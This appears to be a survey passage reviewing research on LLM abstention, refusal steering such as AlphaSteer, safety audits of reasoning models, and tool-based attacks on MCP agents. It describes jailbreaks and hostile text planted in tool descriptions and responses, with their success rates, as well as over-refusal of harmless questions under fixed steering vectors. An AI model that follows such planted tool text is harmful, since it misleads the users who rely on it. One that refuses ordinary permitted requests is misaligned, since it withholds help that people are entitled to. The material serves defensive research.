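Deng's earlier prompts for conversational systems let an LLM either answer an ambiguous question or ask for clarification. *Don't Just Say "I don't know"!* (Deng, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the request for clarification with a statement that the question has no definite answer. The adapted prompts worked poorly. Human evaluators rated the replies from one of them, ProCoT, at 0.57 out of 2 for helpfulness, compared with 0.71 for the same model with no special prompt, so Deng and colleagues turned to training.

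The researchers wrote only 20 pairs of questions by hand, five for each of four types. Changing "moon" to "sun" in "Who was the first astronaut to land on the moon?" makes it an incorrect question, and changing the year in a question about the 2000 Olympics to 3000 makes it futuristic. Incomplete questions leave out a necessary detail. Ambiguous questions can be read in two ways, as in "The teacher spoke to the student with the question. Who had the question?"

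The model then produced its own training data:

1. With the handwritten pairs as examples, it rewrote 5,568 answerable questions from existing datasets as unanswerable ones.
2. It wrote a reply to each. The prompt told it what was wrong with the question and showed it the original, so it only had to explain the problem, not discover it. The prompt also allowed it to ask the user for the missing information, a trace of the earlier work on clarification.
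3. It compared each new question and reply with the original pair and scored the difference from 0 to 100. The researchers kept pairs that scored above 80.
4. They fine-tuned the model on what remained and repeated the process, for three rounds.

The filter only asks the model to compare two texts, so the model doesn't have to judge whether a question is answerable, a skill it lacks. In one example from the instructions, the rewritten passage still said whom the tennis player Marion Bartoli had beaten in the Wimbledon final, so the question of whom she beat remained answerable and the pair scored 0. When the researchers instead had the model grade its replies against a list of principles, detection barely improved and sometimes got worse.

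They tested how well two 7-billion-parameter models could tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones. The table gives F1 scores, where 1 is perfect. The QnotA and KUQP datasets have 320 questions each, and SelfAware has 3,369.

| Model and test | Before training | Best competing method | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, QnotA | 0.547 | 0.575 | 0.679 |
| Vicuna, KUQP | 0.716 | 0.737 | 0.792 |
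| Vicuna, SelfAware | 0.193 | 0.463 | 0.626 |
| LLaMA-2, QnotA | 0.430 | 0.554 | 0.626 |
| LLaMA-2, KUQP | 0.330 | 0.654 | 0.736 |
| LLaMA-2, SelfAware | 0.230 | 0.507 | 0.759 |

Vicuna's score on incorrect questions in QnotA fell from 0.639 to 0.572, a drop that is not visible in the averages. Both models were also still poor at naming what was wrong with a question, with F1 scores of 0.45 or less.

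For written replies, the fairest comparison is with a prompt that tells the model to reply "unanswerable" and explain why if a question has no answer. On the evaluators' scale of 0 to 2, that prompt raised Vicuna's honesty from 0.89 to 1.13, and training raised it to 1.38. The prompt raised helpfulness only from 0.71 to 0.79, while training raised it to 1.24. The main benefit of training was therefore a better explanation.

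### Comparing an answer with its rivals

*Think Twice Before Trusting* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tests, without changing a model's weights, whether the model can judge an answer it has already given. Moxin Li is again the first author and Chua the last, and the acknowledgements thank the NExT Research Center for its support. Self-evaluation is difficult because models tend to favour their own answers, so asking "is this correct?" is likely to produce a yes.

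In their method, the model answers a multiple-choice question, then writes a justification for each option as though it were correct. In a final prompt, the researchers present all the justifications and ask the model for the probability of each answer. The order of the justifications affects the result, so the researchers shuffle them and average the scores.

They measured success by AUROC, roughly the chance that a correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a wrong one. Guessing would score 50%. On GPT-3.5, the method beat every competing method on four of six datasets. On SNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, it scored 77.9%, against 69.0% for the next best. The advantage depended on the model. With the Chinese model GLM-4, the method scored 72.5% on common-sense questions, below the 83.1% for a simpler technique that samples several reasoned answers and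 counts how many agree.

The need for a list of options is a bigger limitation in practice. Open questions don't come with one, so plausible alternatives must first come from another source. Li and colleagues suggest retrieval or another model's predictions.

### Newer models and the cost of abstaining

All these experiments compare methods on fixed models and fixed questions, so a large gap is good evidence that the method made the difference in that setting. But LLaMA-2, Vicuna and GPT-3.5 are now outdated, and the gap is weak evidence of how a method would work on a newer model with different weaknesses. It is also weak evidence of how the method would handle the questions people ordinarily ask, which rarely come in neat pairs.

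Later work shows that the problem persisted. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, on over 35,000 unanswerable questions. One asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight. Larger models abstained hardly any better than small ones. Training for step-by-step reasoning reduced appropriate abstention by 24% on average, and some models expressed doubt while reasoning but then gave a firm answer. Models did best on questions with no known answer and had difficulty with missing details and false premises, which resemble Deng's incomplete and incorrect types. These models have since been superseded, so their scores are not a guide to current ones.

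The main objection to teaching abstention is that a model may start to decline questions it could answer. Deng and colleagues took this risk by fine-tuning only on unanswerable questions, but their models did not reject everything. On SelfAware, where about 31% of the questions are unanswerable, rejecting every question would give an F1 score of at most 0.47, well below the 0.626 and 0.759 in the table. GPT-4 also compared replies to answerable questions before and after training, and preferred the trained model's in 49.7% to 50.7% of cases, essentially a tie. This suggests that training did not make the replies worse, but a count of wrongly declined questions would have measured the risk more directly.

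The drawback is easier to see in *Think Twice Before Trusting*, where withholding up to half of the answers, starting with the least confident, raised accuracy on the rest by around 10% to 30%. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, and the 50 answers it keeps are 90% accurate. It now gives 45 correct answers and withholds 25 others that were also correct. That tradeoff may be worthwhile in medicine but not where wrong answers do little harm.

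Excessive caution seems to be the smaller problem among models without special training to abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues report generally high precision, meaning that when a model abstained, it was usually right to. Their result doesn't establish whether the same is true of models with such training, and the survey cites evidence that asking a model to check itself can make it overly cautious.

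Research in 2026 has aimed for finer control and better measurement. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) aims to make models such as Alibaba's Qwen3 abstain without dedicated training. In *Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models*, Wang and Lu (2026) use reinforcement learning to automatically find questions that a model can and cannot answer, and report that the results are comparable to human-made test sets. *Know2Guess* (2026) makes the model state its confidence from 0 to 100 and choose between answering, admitting that it doesn't know, and refusing on policy grounds. Keeping the last two choices separate prevents a safety refusal from being mistaken for an admission of ignorance.

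## Safety tests: steering refusals and checking released models

Most chatbots decline an openly harmful request, but jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round those refusals, often succeed. One defence is refusal steering, which adds a computed vector to a model's activations while it runs. Researchers average the activations for prompts the model refused, do the same for prompts it answered, and subtract the second average from the first. The difference is the refusal vector r. Adding it to the activation h at a given layer pushes the model towards declining:

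h′ = h + λr

where λ sets the strength. The drawback is that r goes into every prompt, harmless ones included. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, found that a fixed vector made Meta's Llama 3.1 refuse every jailbreak they tried. But on the harmless questions in XSTest, such as how to kill a Python process, the share it answered fell from 92.4% to 4.0%. A weaker dose does less damage. For *Constitutional adapters* (2026), researchers chose a strength that raised over-refusal on XSTest by about 10 points.

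### A vector that depends on the prompt

AlphaSteer computes the steering vector from the prompt's own activation:

h′ = h + λΔh, with Δ = Δ̃P

P is the null-space projection from AlphaEdit. AlphaSteer computes it from the model's activations on about 14,000 harmless prompts. P removes the directions found in those activations, so Δh is close to zero for those prompts. AlphaEdit and AlphaSteer share several authors, including Junfeng Fang and Chua. AlphaSteer's joint first authors were Leheng Sheng of NUS and Changshuo Shen of USTC, and its corresponding author was An Zhang of USTC.

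The matrix Δ̃ comes from about 2,000 harmful prompts. If H has their activations as its columns, and R has a copy of r for each, AlphaSteer picks the Δ̃ that minimises

‖Δ̃PH − R‖² + α‖Δ̃P‖²

The first term is small when every harmful prompt receives something close to r, and the second discourages large changes. The solution is

Δ̃ = RHᵀPᵀ(PHHᵀPᵀ + αPPᵀ)⁺

where ⁺ is the pseudoinverse, which replaces the ordinary inverse when a matrix has none. On Llama 3.1 this took 90 seconds, against 20 minutes to fine-tune the model to refuse the same prompts.

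Suppose an activation has only two numbers, and the second is zero for every sampled harmless prompt. A harmful prompt has the activation (2, 1). P reduces this to (0, 1), which Δ̃ turns into r if we ignore the penalty. Steering adds nothing to a sampled harmless prompt at (3, 0). But it adds half of r to a harmless prompt at (3, 0.5), which is unlike any in the sample, and nothing to a harmful prompt at (2, 0).

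### Results on three models

Sheng and colleagues disguised 100 harmful questions with seven kinds of jailbreak that were not in the training data, and had GPT-4o judge the replies. Their ordinary-task score is the average of results on a test of general instructions, two sets of maths problems and XSTest. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Model | Steering | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless XSTest questions answered | Ordinary-task score |
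|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 49.4 | 92.4 | 67.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed vector | 100 | 4.0 | 29.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AlphaSteer | 92.7 | 91.2 | 67.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 20.6 | 97.2 | 77.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Fixed vector | 100 | 71.6 | 19.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | AlphaSteer | 97.3 | 95.6 | 75.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 24.7 | 82.0 | 63.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Fixed vector | 99.4 | 6.0 | 2.4 |
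| Gemma 2 9B | AlphaSteer | 98.1 | 79.2 | 62.4 |

The refusal rates are averages of the seven rates in the paper, whose own averages for Llama are slightly lower (48.0 and 91.9).

Rival methods reduced performance on ordinary tasks more. With Circuit Breaker, which retrains part of the model, Llama refused 84.4% of jailbreaks and Qwen refused 86.6%, but their ordinary-task scores fell to 43.6 and 33.9. CAST adds the refusal vector only when an activation crosses a threshold. It was the strongest rival on Gemma, at 73.0%, but all three models scored zero on maths with it because its threshold classed maths problems as harmful. Sheng and colleagues ran these rivals themselves, and a better threshold for CAST might have narrowed the gap.

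The size of the gain also depends on the judge. With Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, Llama 3.1 passed 71.0% of the tests without steering and 99.3% with AlphaSteer, so the gain shrinks from 43 points to 28. On one kind of jailbreak, GPT-4o counted no refusals by the unsteered model, while Llama Guard rated every reply safe. An incoherent reply may be harmless without being a refusal, which could explain some of the difference.

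In a harder test, the attacker had full access to the steering method. AlphaSteer still resisted the attack in 95.5% of cases, compared with 57.5% for the unsteered model.

### What the constraint guarantees

Like AlphaEdit, AlphaSteer protects its sample only approximately, because it treats the smallest 60% of the eigenvalues as zero, whatever their size. The protection also covers only the activation at the end of each prompt and has not been proven to extend to the words of the answer. For harmful prompts, AlphaSteer is only fitted to examples and offers no guarantee.

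The 60% setting can be adjusted. Raising it to 99% made Llama 3.1 refuse 98.9% of jailbreaks but cut its ordinary-task score to 42.1. Lowering it to 10% gave a score of 67.4 but reduced refusals to 81.9%. AlphaSteer therefore reduces the trade-off between safety and usefulness but does not remove it.

The number of harmless prompts in the sample matters a lot. When Sheng and colleagues cut it from 14,000 to 3,000, Llama's score on ordinary tasks fell from 67.3 to 52.9, and the share of harmless XSTest questions it answered fell from 91.2% to 58%. The prompts' subject seems to matter less. Leaving out the maths prompts did not lower Llama's maths scores and lowered Qwen's score on the easier maths test only from 95% to 91%, presumably because other prompts use most of the same directions.

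In *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2025) attribute the need for data to the size of Δ, which has about 16.8 million entries per layer for Llama 3.1 and can easily overfit a small sample. Their method trains a simple classifier at each layer to decide how strongly to steer. It outperformed AlphaSteer at making text less toxic, which is a different task from refusing requests.

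### Tests by other researchers

In *LLM-VA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested AlphaSteer on 12 models with between 3 and 15 billion weights, using prompts each model had originally handled wrongly. AlphaSteer was the best existing method, but their own method scored 11.45% higher on F1. The choice of prompts probably explains part of that gap, because half the test sets consisted of harmless requests that the model already refused, and AlphaSteer leaves responses to harmless prompts unchanged.

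*TERM* (2026) reports an over-refusal rate on Gemma 2 of 20.8% for AlphaSteer and 5.2% for a new method. Unsteered Gemma failed to fully answer 18% of the same questions, so AlphaSteer added less than 3 percentage points. The comparison relies on figures from AlphaSteer's own paper, not a new test.

Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) created *PatchBench*, a more demanding test that includes harmless prompts closely resembling harmful ones. They collected 400 cases in which one of eight models had given usable help with a harmful request. For each case, they generated 19 harmful variants and 10 harmless prompts with similar wording or structure. They then tested four steering methods, including AlphaSteer and AdaSteer, an earlier method also co-authored by Chua. General ability could stay almost unchanged while refusals of the similar harmless prompts rose sharply. This finding is about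 the methods as a group, but it fits a weakness in AlphaSteer's design, since its 14,000 general prompts may not cover the directions that these harmless prompts use.

AlphaSteer did much worse against a kind of jailbreak absent from the original tests. *J-Anchor* (2026) reports that when AlphaSteer's official code was tested, roughly 43% to 51% of attacks succeeded, rising to between 79% and 90% for a stronger version of the attack. AlphaSteer still refused only about 2% to 9% of harmless requests. With a fixed vector, fewer attacks succeeded, but the models refused about a third to a half of harmless requests.

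Llama 3.1 8B came out in 2024 but was still a standard test model when Canesse and colleagues used it in late 2026. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test larger models or models trained to reason step by step.

### Reasoning models and the models beneath them

A steering experiment compares one model with and without an intervention, so it can show that the intervention caused the difference. An audit tests models as their developers released them. It can reveal problems that no experiment was designed to find, but it usually doesn't establish their cause.

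In *SafeMLRM*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2025) audited five open multimodal models trained to reason before answering, and compared them with the four ordinary models they were built from. The requests covered ten topics, from fraud to financial advice, and were sent both plainly and as jailbreaks. GPT-4o-mini rated each reply from 0 to 5 for harm, and a rating of 4 or 5 counted as a successful attack.

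The results section gives a success rate of 59.52% for the reasoning models and 28.22% for the base models, a gap of 31.30 points. The abstract instead reports a rate "37.44% higher" and attributes the difference to attacks. The paper's detailed ratings suggest that safety deteriorated mostly on plain requests. The table averages those ratings over the ten topics in MM-SafetyBench, one of the two benchmarks.

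| Reasoning model | Base model | Plain requests, base → reasoning | Jailbreaks, base → reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Onevision | Qwen2.5-VL | 1.5 → 3.6 | 3.6 → 4.2 |
| MM-Eureka | Qwen2.5-VL | 1.5 → 3.2 | 3.6 → 3.9 |
| Mulberry-Qwen | Qwen2-VL | 1.2 → 3.3 | 3.9 → 4.3 |
| Mulberry-LLaVA | LLaVA-NeXT | 1.7 → 3.4 | 3.8 → 3.7 |
| Mulberry-Llama | Llama 3.2 Vision | 2.3 → 2.0 | 2.5 → 3.4 |

Most base models already gave harmful replies to jailbreaks, so they had little room to get worse. Fang and colleagues single out Mulberry-Llama as a possible blueprint for safer reasoning models because its scores improved, but they improved only on plain requests. With jailbreaks, its average harmfulness rating rose more than any other model's.

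The paper reports a 25-fold increase in successful attacks, but only for one pair of models on one topic, illegal activity, where the success rate rose from under 3% to over 50%. The average increase on that topic was 3.79-fold.

Fang and colleagues also gave three of the models 1,000 jailbreak prompts to see how often they corrected themselves, meaning that they gave a safe answer after unsafe reasoning. The rate is 16.9% in the abstract, 16.23% in the introduction and 12.4% in the results. The results section also reports that 90.9% of unsafe reasoning led to an unsafe answer, which would put the rate at 9.1%. Even the lowest figure may be too high, since a drop in the rating from 4 to 3 counts as a correction. *Think in Safety* (2025), by another team, reports that encouraging such models to correct themselves as they reason made them safer on several benchmarks.

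Fang and colleagues call the loss of safety a "reasoning tax", but their design can't show that reasoning caused it. Further training of any kind might have weakened the refusals, much as thousands of factual edits seem to have done in LLaMA3. A fairer test would be to train the same base models just as much on material without reasoning. Newer models have replaced all five, although anyone who kept the weights can still run them.

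### Tools from third parties

An AI agent carries out tasks by calling outside services, such as a shop or a weather feed. Many agents connect to these services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in November 2024. In *We Should Identify and Mitigate Third-Party Safety Risks in MCP-Powered Agent Systems*, Fang, Yao and colleagues (2025) argue that MCP changes who the attacker is. Jailbreak researchers usually assume a hostile user, but with MCP the company behind a service may have a financial reason to mislead the agent, even if the user and the model's developer are both honest.

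They tested eight models on 20 shopping and crafting tasks, placing hostile text in either a tool's description or its response. The simplest attack succeeded 10% of the time against ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro, 21% against OpenAI's GPT-4o, 22% against OpenAI's o1 and 67% against Alibaba's Qwen3-14B. One disguised form of the attack did worse than the simplest one on five of the eight models, although the paper concludes that disguising the attack raises the success rate by a large margin. The scores come from an OpenAI moderation tool that the paper elsewhere finds unreliable at spotting malicious services.

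Defences helped only partly. The three models asked to identify malicious services caught every simple attack but missed some disguised ones. Having GPT-4o-mini clean up a tool's response generally lowered the attacks' success rate, but it sometimes removed information the agent needed.

The paper calls for shared benchmarks and data, tests that simulate attacks by tool providers, and models trained to recognise hostile tool responses. It also recommends safeguards that inspect the services themselves. New tools would start in a restricted environment and be certified through repeated testing, under common international auditing standards.

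Fang and colleagues take seriously the objection that better models will solve the problem without special measures. They reply that resisting attacks through tools requires a model to recognise deeper malicious intent. But their results partly support the objection, since GPT-4o was less vulnerable than the smaller GPT-4o-mini to all six kinds of attack, and Qwen3-32B less vulnerable than Qwen3-14B. The larger models still failed between 11% and 49% of the time. All eight models tested have since been superseded, so these rates are weak evidence about current agents.

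The concern remains more current than the figures. The 2026 survey *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* treats attacks through tool protocols as an established risk and notes that a tool's description can bias an agent before the tool runs.

Jingnan Zheng, An Zhang, Chua and others have also developed two checks that work outside the model. ALI-Agent (2024) uses an agent to assess whether a model follows human values, and RSafe (2025) is a safeguard trained to reason about safety. At the centre's 2026 workshop, Dan Zhang of NUS spoke about scaling up trust in systems of agents, and a panel then discussed the risks and opportunities of these systems.
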